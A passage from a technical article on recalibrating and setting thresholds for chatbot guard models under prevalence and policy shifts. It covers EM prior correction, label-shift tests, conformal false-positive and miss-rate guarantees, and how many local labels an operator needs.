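The method is less exact on real scores. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and applied it to test sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, EM estimated its share at 14.7% on average, and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with EM's estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share. But an error of almost five points would be more than twice the total share of violations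 in the invented deployment.

### Calibrating first

EM treats each score as a correct probability for the developer's data, so it can fail badly when the scores aren't calibrated to that data. In the invented deployment, the raw scores average 0.01, 0.50 and 0.95 in the three bands, all lower than the calibrated scores. Assuming again that the developer's data were 20% unsafe, EM's estimate of the unsafe share of traffic would shrink to zero, and the correction would then reduce every probability to zero.

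Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the classifier on labeled source data before running EM. They found that temperature scaling was often not enough, because it left the average score for a class too high or too low. Adding a constant for each class largely removed this bias. With two classes, their method is equivalent to Platt scaling.

One of their tests used photographs of the retina, graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 by the severity of diabetic eye disease. In the source data, 73% of the eyes were healthy. The table shows the error after a simulated shift to 90% healthy, with 500 labeled source images for calibration. The error is the median squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old prevalence, averaged over the five grades.

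| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature plus constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.023 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.055 |
| Regularized confusion matrix | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.038 |

The confusion-matrix methods in the table average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the regularized version for small samples, where inverting a noisy matrix can give very inaccurate estimates. It was the best of the three methods without calibration, while EM was the best with proper calibration. But calibrating on 500 images made EM slightly worse when the simulated shift went the other way, to 50% healthy. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a newer estimator that beat EM on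 two standard image datasets.

To estimate the developer's prevalence, Alexandari and colleagues average the calibrated scores on the developer's held-out data instead of using the share of unsafe labels. If the two differ because the scores are biased, EM that starts from the label share estimates a shift even when there is none.

### Adding a few local labels to a lot of developer data

An operator with some local labels can use them for the prevalence alone and leave the shape of the recalibration function to the developer's larger dataset. Sun and colleagues analyze a composite estimator of this kind:

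1. Fit a recalibration function h to the developer's labeled data, using bins with equal counts.
2. Estimate the two prevalences from the shares of unsafe labels in the developer's and operator's samples.
3. Apply h to each new score and then correct the result with the odds formula.

Recalibration risk is the mean squared difference between the recalibrated output and the true probability given the score. It is the sum of a squared calibration error and a sharpness risk, which measures the information lost when messages with different true probabilities get the same output. More bins reduce the sharpness risk but leave fewer labels for estimating each bin. The best number of bins grows as the cube root of the number of labels.

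For the composite estimator, Sun and colleagues prove that

local risk ≤ 2 × [((ρ₀ − ρ₁)/(ρ₀ + ρ₁))² + (w_max³/w_min²) × developer risk]

Here w₁ is the operator's share of unsafe messages divided by the developer's, w₀ is the same ratio for safe messages, and w_max and w_min are the larger and smaller of the two. Each ρ is an estimated ratio divided by the true one, so the first term is zero when the estimated prevalences are exact. That term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of local labels, so cutting the risk to a tenth takes ten times as many, compared with about 32 times as many for binning the local labels directly.

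In a simulation where the unsafe share fell from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 developer labels and 100 local ones, the composite estimator had a risk of 0.0034. Recalibrating on the developer's data alone gave 0.019, correcting only the prevalence gave 0.026, and binning the local labels gave 0.051. The last figure makes local recalibration look worse than it is, because almost all of that risk came from sorting messages into a handful of bins. Sun and colleagues did not include Platt scaling in the comparison, although it has exactly the right shape for the normal distributions that the simulated classes follow.

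The bound is also of little use at low prevalence. For a shift from 50% to 2% unsafe, w₁ is 0.04 and w₀ is 1.96, so the bound multiplies the developer risk by about 9,400. At 2% unsafe, the full guarantee at 90% confidence requires at least about 6,900 local labels. The estimator may do well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An operator with 400 labels who can't get the developer's data can fit an intercept to the local labels instead with little loss, since that estimates the same single number without the developer's prevalence.

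### Why unlabeled traffic cannot reveal a changed definition

Suppose two operators receive the same 100,000 messages a day and use the same guard model. In the earlier fiction example, the middle band consists of 3,200 requests for explicit fiction and 800 requests for drug doses. The first operator forbids both, so 5,175 messages a day break its policy. The second allows fiction, so 1,975 do. An estimator that uses only the developer's data and unlabeled local messages has the same input for both operators, so it must return the same prevalence. The true values are 5.2% and 2.0%, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 1.6 percentage points for one of them. Better scores or more traffic would not help, because the operators differ only in their policies, which are not part of the estimator's input.

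The confusion-matrix estimate of 2.2% is calculated from the developer's two error rates and the share of traffic flagged, none of which changes when the operator rewrites its policy. At best, it estimates the share of messages that break the developer's policy. It is close to the second operator's true share of 2.0% only by luck. Under that operator's policy, flagging everything above 0.1 catches 76% of violations instead of 95%, and the false-positive rate is 3.6% instead of 3%. The effects of these two differences on the estimate nearly cancel. For the first operator, the same estimate is less than half the true value.

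EM has the same problem. It may converge smoothly and still estimate the prevalence of content the operator doesn't care about. Even the correct prevalence wouldn't be enough, because the odds formula multiplies the odds for fiction requests and dosage requests by the same factor.

Lipton and colleagues state that estimating a shift without target labels requires assumptions about the shift. They associate label shift with cases where the label causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms. This only partly fits a guard model. A surge of malicious users does produce more messages of a familiar kind, but a policy label is a judgment made after the message is written, and that judgment can change while the message stays the same. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that the interpretation of a deviation in its test statistic depends on the assumption.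 The deviation means that prevalence changed if each class of messages looks as it did before, but that the labeling rule changed if the overall mix of messages is fixed.

### Where the correction works

Prior correction is useful after the operator has recalibrated with local labels, if prevalence later changes but the policy doesn't. Suppose a wave of abuse raises prevalence in the invented deployment from 2% to 6%, and the new violations resemble the old ones. The share of messages scoring above 0.1 rises from 5.0% to 7.9%. Using the local detection rate of 76% and false-positive rate of 3.6%, the confusion-matrix formula estimates the new prevalence at 6.0%. The odds formula then multiplies each message's odds of being unsafe by 3.2, which raises the probabilities for the three score bands from 0.5%, 20% and 70% to 1.6%, 44% and 88%.

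The operator has to estimate those rates from 400 labels, and with only eight violations, the detection rate has a standard error of about 15 points. The change in prevalence is easier to estimate than prevalence itself, because an error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimates before and after the wave by almost the same amount and largely cancels. The change is about 2.9 points divided by t − f. For detection rates between 61% and 91%, the increase is 3.3 to 5.1 points, so the operator can at least be sure that violations have become much more common. The calculation fails if the wave consists of a new kind of attack that the guard model scores differently.

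The correction can also undo deliberate oversampling. An operator with too few labeled violations might collect 200 confirmed ones from moderators' records and add 200 random safe messages. Platt scaling fitted to this set gives probabilities for traffic that is half unsafe. If only 2% of the real traffic is unsafe, subtracting 3.9 from the log-odds corrects for the difference, so a fitted probability of 0.70 becomes 0.045. The operator still needs a random sample of traffic to estimate the 2%.

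Saerens and colleagues point out that this works only if the examples were chosen by label alone. Records that contain only violations the guard model caught break this condition, because those violations all have high scores. Sampling by score also breaks it and requires weights instead.

### Testing the assumption with a few labels

Saerens and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test and Lipton and colleagues' comparison of the classifier's outputs on old and new data both assume label shift. They check whether prevalence changed, on the assumption that nothing else did.

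Vaz and colleagues use unlabeled traffic to test whether label shift holds. Under label shift, the distribution of local scores must be a mixture of the developer's safe and unsafe score distributions in some proportion. If no proportion fits, label shift is false. But the mixture can also fit when label shift is false. Vaz and colleagues construct an example in which this happens because the safe messages change. It can also happen when the operator defines unsafe content differently from the developer. For example, if the operator's traffic is identical to the developer's, the mixture fits perfectly at the developer's prevalence, whatever the operator's policy.

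Local labels remove this blind spot because they allow a comparison within each class. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) describes a permutation test for this purpose. The test pools developer and local examples with the same label, then repeatedly shuffles the tags that record each example's source and recalculates the difference between the two groups. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the analyst rejects label shift. The test keeps its stated rate of false alarms at any sample size, but it may miss a real difference when the sample is small.

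The simplest check for an operator is to compare the scores of local violations with those of the developer's unsafe examples. Suppose 70% of the developer's unsafe examples score above 0.9, but only 35% of violations in the invented deployment do. With eight local violations, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects this difference only 42% of the time. With 30, it does so about 99% of the time, but the operator would have to label about 1,500 random messages to find that many. Comparing scores can also miss a policy that replaces one category with another that has similar scores, so the operator should still check residuals by category.

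Polo and colleagues also test directly whether the labeling rule, P(y | x), has changed. They replace the local labels with random draws from a model's probabilities and check whether the real labels look different from the draws. The test's false-alarm rate depends on how accurate those probabilities are, so a badly calibrated guard model would make the labeling rule appear to have changed when it hadn't.

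Labels often arrive a few at a time, and an operator may want to know early whether a planned correction is helping. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a test that the operator can check after every label without raising the false-alarm rate. For each labeled message, the operator divides the probability the corrected score gave the observed label by the probability the original score gave it. The operator then multiplies these ratios across messages. If the original scores are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20.

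Correcting from 20% to 2% prevalence lowers a score of 0.70 to 0.16. If a message with that original score is labeled safe, the product is multiplied by 0.84/0.30 = 2.8. If it is labeled unsafe, the product is multiplied by 0.16/0.70 = 0.23. Three safe labels in a row on such messages bring the product to 22, enough to reject the original scores. A safe label on a message that scored 0.05 multiplies the product by only 1.05, so rejecting the original scores would take about 64 of those labels. The operator may choose which messages to label next, but must fix the correction before seeing any of their labels.

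Choi, whose experiments simulate numerical outcomes instead of classes, cautions that a rejection doesn't measure the size of the shift, because a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size can also pass. A rejection also doesn't establish the cause. An operator would see the same three safe labels on messages that scored 0.70 whether violations had become rarer, the guard model had been overconfident from the start, or the local policy allowed something the developer's policy forbids.

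## Conformal thresholds and what they guarantee

The corrections so far aim to make probabilities accurate but don't guarantee an error rate on new messages. An operator who mainly needs to keep the false-positive rate below a limit, such as 1%, can instead set a threshold directly. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, gives this threshold a guarantee that holds for any guard model and any number of labels. It assumes that the labeled and new messages are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

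### A p-value from safe examples

Take n messages that local annotators labeled safe, and call the guard model's scores for them the calibration scores. For a new message x with score s(x), the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few safe messages score as high as x. Suppose nine safe calibration messages score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. A new message with a score of 0.70 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/10 = 0.2. A message with a score of 0.90 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/10 = 0.1.

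If the system flags every message with p(x) ≤ α, the false-positive rate is at most α. Suppose the new message is safe. Its score and the n calibration scores are then exchangeable, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (highest) to n + 1. Without ties, p(x) is this rank divided by n + 1, so the system flags the message only if the rank is at most k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only lower this probability, because the formula counts every tied calibration score as higher.

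The proof doesn't depend on how good the guard model is. With α = 1%, a model that gave random scores would also meet the limit, but it would catch only about 1% of violations. Calibration doesn't matter either. The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves every p-value unchanged.

In the invented deployment, about 392 of the 400 randomly sampled messages are labeled safe. For a false-positive limit of 1%, k is 3, so the system flags messages that score above the third-highest score among these safe messages. Its false-positive rate averages 3/393, or 0.8%. For a limit of 5%, it flags messages that score above the 19th-highest safe score.

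### Limiting the miss rate

The same argument works in the other direction with m messages that local annotators labeled unsafe:

p_unsafe(x) = (1 + number of unsafe calibration scores ≤ s(x)) / (m + 1)

If the system passes a message only when p_unsafe(x) ≤ β, it passes at most a fraction β of violations. The operator has only eight labeled violations, so p_unsafe is never below 1/9. At β = 25%, the system passes messages that score below the second-lowest of the eight, but at β = 10% it can't pass any.

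In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) apply this construction to whole conversations. Their system updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold using only malicious conversations, so the guarantee limits the share of attacks that obtain an unsafe answer. A limit on the share of all conversations would be much weaker, because most conversations are harmless. They found no violations of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier. In one of these combinations, the guarantee also held with as few as 15 calibration conversations.

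Conformal calibration can treat conversations as exchangeable, but not the messages within one, because an attacker adapts from turn to turn. False positives also accumulate over a conversation. If the guard model has a 1% chance of flagging each safe message, independently of the others, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one flag. An operator who ends conversations after a single flag should therefore calibrate the threshold on each conversation's highest score.

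### Safe, unsafe or send to a person

An operator can use both p-values together. "Safe" is a plausible label if p(x) > α, and "unsafe" is plausible if p_unsafe(x) > β. The system passes a message if only "safe" is plausible, blocks it if only "unsafe" is, and sends it to a person if both are. At most a share α of safe messages are then blocked automatically, and at most a share β of violations pass without review.

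Suppose that the operator in the invented deployment knew the score distributions exactly, and that scores within each band were unrelated to whether a message is a violation. With α = 1% and β = 25%, the system would pass about 95,100 messages a day, block 1,850 and send 3,050 to reviewers, who would find about 610 violations. The operator could still meet a β of 10%, but reviewers would then receive about 58,650 messages a day, which is most of the traffic, because so many violations have low scores.

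*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proves that thresholds on the true class probabilities would leave the fewest ambiguous cases for any pair of error limits. The better a guard model ranks inputs, the closer it comes to this minimum.

Sometimes neither label is plausible. With α = 5% and β = 30% in the deployment, the cutoff for blocking is below the cutoff for passing, so messages that score between them qualify for both blocking and passing. Sadinle and colleagues note that this gap appears when the classes are well separated relative to the error limits, which means the operator can set stricter limits. Here, lowering β to about 24% closes the gap without sending any messages to reviewers.

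Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, warn that sets of plausible labels can be disappointing with only two classes, since a set containing both provides no information. They suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful in that case.

### Separate limits for each class

Standard conformal prediction pools safe and unsafe examples and guarantees only that the set of plausible labels includes the true one for, say, 95% of all messages. This guarantee is almost worthless when violations are rare, because a system that called every message in the deployment safe would be right 98% of the time and miss every violation. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate the problem with two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. The pooled guarantee holds, but most of the rule's errors are on the smaller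 class.

Separate limits also hold under label shift. The false-positive guarantee relies only on comparing new safe messages with old ones, and the miss-rate guarantee relies on the same comparison for violations. Under label shift, the messages within each class look as they did before, so both guarantees hold at any prevalence. If prevalence in the deployment rises from 2% to 6%, the system still blocks at most 1% of safe messages, while the share of blocked messages that are violations rises from 47% to 74%. Calibrated probabilities would need a correction, as follows from the odds formula.

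Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a shift in the shares of three classes, and the pooled method missed its target. Weighting the calibration examples by the change in class shares restored the guarantee, but those weights usually have to be estimated. Separate thresholds need no weights, but they require calibration examples for each class and leave more messages with several plausible labels.

### Controlling other error measures

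Not every miss is equally bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee from a yes-or-no error to any loss between 0 and a maximum B that can only fall as the system becomes stricter. The operator chooses the least strict threshold for which

(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the worst possible loss, included for the message that hasn't arrived yet. The expected loss on that message is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as the p-value rule.

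Suppose an operator has 99 labeled violations, assigns a loss of 1 to a missed extreme violation and 0.2 to a missed mild one, and wants an average loss of at most 0.05. The total loss on the calibration examples can be at most 4, which allows four extreme misses or 20 mild ones. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the share averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits.

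The method can fail badly for losses that don't always fall as the system gets stricter. An important example is the share of flags that are false alarms, which can move either way when the threshold changes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle such measures by testing thresholds one by one:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
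2. For each threshold, test the hypothesis that its error measure exceeds α.
3. Keep the thresholds for which the test rejects this hypothesis, after allowing for the number of tests.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes its test meets the limit, so the operator can pick whichever catches the most violations. The simplest way to account for many tests is to divide δ by their number. With 100 thresholds and δ = 10%, each test must reach a significance level of 0.1%. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the most promising threshold and stops at the first failure, which lets each test use the full 10%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that the guarantee of fixed-sequence testing does not require the error measure to move in one direction as the threshold changes.

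The method can also impose several limits at once, and it returns no threshold if it can't confirm that any meets them all. In the deployment, no single threshold gives both a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 25%, so the system needs reviewers for messages that score between two thresholds.

A limit on the share of flags that are false alarms is hard to certify with 400 random labels, because only about four of them have scores above 0.9. Even if three of those four are violations, a binomial test gives a p-value of 0.31 for the hypothesis that half of such flags are false. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that conformal risk control can work for measures like this, but only if the calibration sample is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

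### A test on phishing email

*ConformalGuard* compared conformal thresholds with other methods on public email collections. The task was to separate legitimate messages from phishing and spam with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The conformal thresholds came from 2,000 legitimate emails, and the other methods used a separate validation set. The test covered a fine-tuned BERT classifier and two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were prompted for a probability of phishing.

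| Model | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, raw threshold | Recall, raw threshold | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For Claude and GPT-4o, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the raw threshold. Neither method can reverse the order of two scores or separate two emails that both scored 0.9. Claude's 11 scores were all multiples of 0.05, with none between 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold can only fall between two neighboring values, and all three methods placed it between the same two.

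The conformal threshold fell between a different pair of scores. Chance alone can't explain why the raw threshold for Claude overshot its target by so much. A cutoff with a true false-positive rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, but a 1% limit allows only 17. The treatment of ties is a more likely cause. For instance, if the 99th percentile of the scores is 0.7, a rule that flags everything at or above 0.7 flags every email tied at that value. The conformal formula flags a group of tied emails only if the whole group fits within the limit. An operator could probably have found the same cutoff by counting false positives at each possible position.

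### Scores with few distinct values

Coarse scores limit the operating points that any method can reach. One GPT-4o cutoff had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the next had a rate of 1.5%, so meeting a 1% limit meant using the first and losing a third of its recall. Claude's results were identical for limits of 1% and 5%. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that similar plateaus made precise risk control difficult for a language model that states its confidence in words.

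Averaging several runs gives finer scores. When *ConformalGuard* ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its output, one run produced 33 distinct scores and a recall of 28.5% under the conformal threshold. Averaging three runs produced 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%. The false-positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases. The operator must pay for three runs per message and choose the averaging procedure before calibrating.

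Breaking ties at random uses fewer resources, and it raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, and using a different set of random numbers changed the decision for 7% of emails. This randomness would be hard to justify to a user whose message the system blocked.

A guard model that returns only a verdict, without a score, gives the operator no threshold to adjust. On one dataset, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem found that GPT-4.1 let 73% of attacks through and stopped no harmless conversations. An operator would accept a few false positives to catch more attacks, but cannot make that trade with verdicts alone.

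### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit on the false-positive rate holds on average over the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. But the operator draws one sample and uses its threshold for every message. If the highest safe scores in that sample are unusually low, the system will flag too many safe messages until someone recalibrates it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, therefore propose adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration samples.

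Learn then Test gives the same kind of assurance for a single threshold, but the threshold must be stricter. With 392 examples labeled safe and a limit of 5%, the ordinary conformal threshold flags 18 of them. If the operator accepts only a 10% chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5%, a binomial test allows at most 13 to be flagged.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each category of message or group of users. Suppose 5% of safe messages on a health service are questions about medication, and the system flags 15% of these but 0.26% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but people who ask about their medication face 15 times that rate. Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee accuracy for every individual input without further assumptions, unless it always returns every label.

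An operator can set separate risk limits for a few groups chosen in advance. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for an AI agent's tool calls, where some fields are more dangerous than others. It gives each type of field its own threshold and risk limit, and pools high-risk types that it can't certify separately. Each group needs its own labeled examples, so an operator with 400 labels can cover very few groups.

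A conformal p-value estimates how often safe messages score at least as high as a given message, not the probability that the message is safe. In the deployment, only 0.3% of safe messages score above 0.9, so a message just above that score has a p-value of about 0.003 with a large calibration sample. Yet 30% of messages in the upper band are safe, because safe messages are much more common overall. An operator who used the p-value as the probability of safety in the cost rule would greatly overestimate the risk.

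All of these guarantees apply to "safe" messages as the calibration labels define them. In the earlier example, the developer forbids both explicit fiction and advice on drug doses, while the operator forbids only the advice. If the operator calibrates on messages that are safe under the developer's policy, the sample contains no explicit fiction. A threshold set to limit false positives to 1% would then fall just below 0.1, and the system would flag all 3,200 fiction requests. Under the operator's policy, the false-positive rate would be 4.2%.

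Using the guard model's own judgments as labels causes a similar problem. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies an upper limit on the risk of a chatbot's output, but defines that risk as one minus the guard model's probability that the output is safe. If the guard model assigns a high probability of being safe to output the operator forbids, the certified risk stays low.

### Calibration examples that differ from live traffic

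Even correct labels don't help if the calibration messages are unlike the traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) with detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The table shows the false-positive rate on ToxicChat, one collection of real prompts, for MTK, a detector that reads a chatbot's internal activations.

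| Chatbot | Threshold from curated prompts | Threshold from real-user prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts could produce a false-alarm rate of about 9% by chance, but all four rates in the first column are higher. Calibrating on equally small samples of real-user prompts gave lower rates than calibrating on Dolly, so sample size wasn't the cause. The curated prompts had lower scores, partly because the detector also used prompts from Dolly as its reference examples of harmless text. At the invented deployment's volume, a rate of 27.2% instead of 5% would mean about 26,700 false alarms a day instead of 4,900.

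Smaller differences between calibration and deployment data can also break a strict limit. *ConformalGuard* calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on legitimate emails from another, and the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. If the two distributions of safe messages differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the false-positive rate can reach α + ε, where α is the limit. With a limit of 1%, a difference of three percentage points could raise the rate to 4%.

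A random sample of the operator's own traffic avoids this problem at launch. Calibrating on messages that the guard model has already passed makes the threshold too low, because those messages all have low scores. If traffic later changes in a known way, weighted conformal methods can sometimes correct for the change.

The limit on the miss rate is more likely to fail than the limit on false positives, because attackers can change their methods while ordinary users have no reason to. When Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, their guarantee held in most cases but not all.

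New calibration examples can correct a classifier's threshold, but they don't improve its scores. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of two models that accept images, then moved them between two safety benchmarks. Thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark gave rates from 1.7% to 79.5% on the other. Resetting the thresholds with harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the rates to between 4.2% and 5.1%, although these rates were measured on the same examples used to set the thresholds. Recall then averaged 6% to 14%, compared with 34% to 89% for classifiers trained on the new benchmark. The transferred scores had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, and even thresholds chosen using the test labels raised average recall to at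 most 15%.

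## How many local labels are needed

The number of labels an operator needs depends on the goal. When violations are rare, it depends mostly on how many of the labeled messages are unsafe. At the invented deployment's prevalence, a random sample of 50 messages has a 37% chance of containing no violations, and a sample of 100 has a 14% chance. A sample of 400 contains eight violations on average, but about one in ten such samples contains four or fewer.

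A random sample without violations still puts an upper bound on their prevalence. If 100 randomly chosen examples are all labeled safe, the operator can be 95% confident that prevalence is below 3%. For n examples the bound is about 3/n, because at that prevalence the chance of finding no violations is (1 − 3/n)^n, which is close to e^(−3), or 5%.

### Correcting the intercept

The standard error of the log-odds of prevalence is the square root of 1/(unsafe labels) + 1/(safe labels). With 8 unsafe and 392 safe labels,

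√(1/8 + 1/392) = 0.357

Nearly all of the standard error in the log-odds comes from the eight unsafe labels. Another 392 safe labels would lower it only from 0.357 to 0.355. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.70, each way, which changes the odds by a factor of e^0.70, or about 2. An estimated prevalence of 2% is therefore compatible with a true prevalence of about 1% to 4%.

An intercept fitted to a guard model's scores is slightly less certain than this. If the slope is known, its standard error is

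1/√(Σ p(1 − p))

where p is each message's corrected probability. Messages with probabilities near 0 or 1 add little to the sum. In the deployment, p(1 − p) averages 0.0132, so 400 labels give a standard error of 0.43, and the odds are uncertain by a factor of 2.3 each way. For the middle band, where the true share of violations is 20%, the estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 37%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the operator flags messages with more than a 10% chance of being harmful and will almost always correctly flag the middle band. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and the operator should let the band pass, but would wrongly flag it with about a quarter of samples.

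Estimating the odds to within a factor of 1.5 takes labels for about 1,800 randomly sampled examples, including about 35 violations. Estimating them to within a factor of 1.25 takes about 5,800, including about 115 violations.

### Measured learning curves

The closest published test of an intercept correction for a changed definition uses emotion classifiers. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) uses three datasets that share five label names, such as fear and surprise, but follow different annotation rules. One fear classifier flagged 71% of the texts as fearful and another flagged 8% of the same texts, although they ranked the texts similarly.

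Öhman and Koufakou moved classifiers between the datasets and measured their excess Brier score, the extra squared error compared with a classifier trained on the target dataset. It averaged 0.112 without correction, 0.031 with a fitted intercept, 0.029 with Platt scaling and 0.023 with isotonic regression. Two of the three target datasets had thousands of labels for fitting these corrections, so isotonic regression's small lead does not apply to an operator with a few hundred labels.

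They then repeated the intercept and Platt corrections with 25, 50 and 100 labels. On XED, a collection of movie subtitles, 50 random labels did almost as well as all 2,810. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, small samples often contained no examples of the rarer emotions, in which case the procedure left the scores uncorrected. When every sample was guaranteed to contain both classes, 25 labels came close to the result with all 5,426, so the problem was a lack of positive examples rather than of labels in general.

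On the third dataset, BRIGHTER, adding labels barely changed the error, and Öhman and Koufakou conclude that the remaining gap is not due to having too few labels. But BRIGHTER has only 115 examples for fitting corrections, so their results can't show whether 1,000 labels would reduce the error.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared four methods on Laya, an open model that chooses among options its user defines. They grouped 1,065 synthetic questions by type and number of options, and fitted a separate correction for each group. The average ECE across groups was 0.143 before correction. Fitting a temperature on ten labels per group lowered it to 0.089, and using nearly all the data lowered it to 0.073. The other methods needed more labels to reach a similarly low ECE.

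About 30% of Laya's answers were wrong, so even ten labels included about three wrong answers. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of random messages an operator would have to label to find the same number of violations at 2% prevalence.

| Method | Labels per group | Wrong answers among them | Equivalent random labels at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 3 | 150 |
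| Platt scaling | 20 | 6 | 300 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 12 | 600 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 24 | 1,200 |

The conversion is rough, and the counts are probably optimistic, because a language model wrote and labeled all the questions. When Khan and Misri tested the temperatures on a question set held out from fitting, ECE was 0.099. Temperature scaling also has the wrong form for a changed definition, however few labels it needs. At 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error.

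Different groups may need separate corrections. In Khan and Misri's data, the model was overconfident in one large group and underconfident in another, and using a single temperature for all groups raised overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. But each correction needs its own labels, and an operator who splits 400 random labels evenly among five groups has only 80 labels and fewer than two violations in each group.

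Groups can share labels if their recalibration curves have a similar shape. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026) proves that the smallest worst-case squared error any method can achieve with n labels is of order 1/n for a constant offset and n^(−2/3) for an arbitrary increasing curve. Ignoring constants, 400 labels give typical errors of 0.05 for the offset and 0.14 for the curve. With many groups, the operator can learn the common shape from all the labels and use each group's own labels only for its offset.

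Their simulations also suggest choosing one method for all groups. When they picked a method for each group by cross-validation on that group's labels, the median error was about 2.5 times that of the best fixed method. When they instead chose one method for all groups based on the groups' summed errors, the error was never more than 1.4 times that of the best.

Recalibrating on too few labels can increase error. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, the uncorrected grades had an average error of 0.454. With 50 labels, fitting a two-parameter curve raised it to 0.457 and isotonic regression raised it to 0.461. With 100 labels, both methods improved on the uncorrected grades.

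A learning curve can also flatten while most of the error remains. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for questions its users write, on tasks including toxicity and hate speech detection. Calibrating Jev on more than about 100 labels helped little, and even with 400, calibration closed a median of only 23% of the gap between Jev and classifiers trained on each task's full dataset. A Qwen language model fine-tuned on 500 labels, with several hundred more for validation, closed 97% of the gap.

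In other comparisons, a new classifier needed anywhere from 100 labels to several thousand to overtake a fixed one. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters passed Jev between 500 and 2,500 labels on three text-classification datasets. *MedJev* (2026) compared recalibration with training new classifiers for medical predictions, using 25 to 1,000 labels. Recalibration improved the probabilities with fewer labels. The new classifiers ranked patients as well as the fixed model after about 100 labels for one kind of hospital admission and about 1,000 for readmission. They did not catch up within 1,000 labels for deaths in the hospital.

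### The claim that 50 labels are enough

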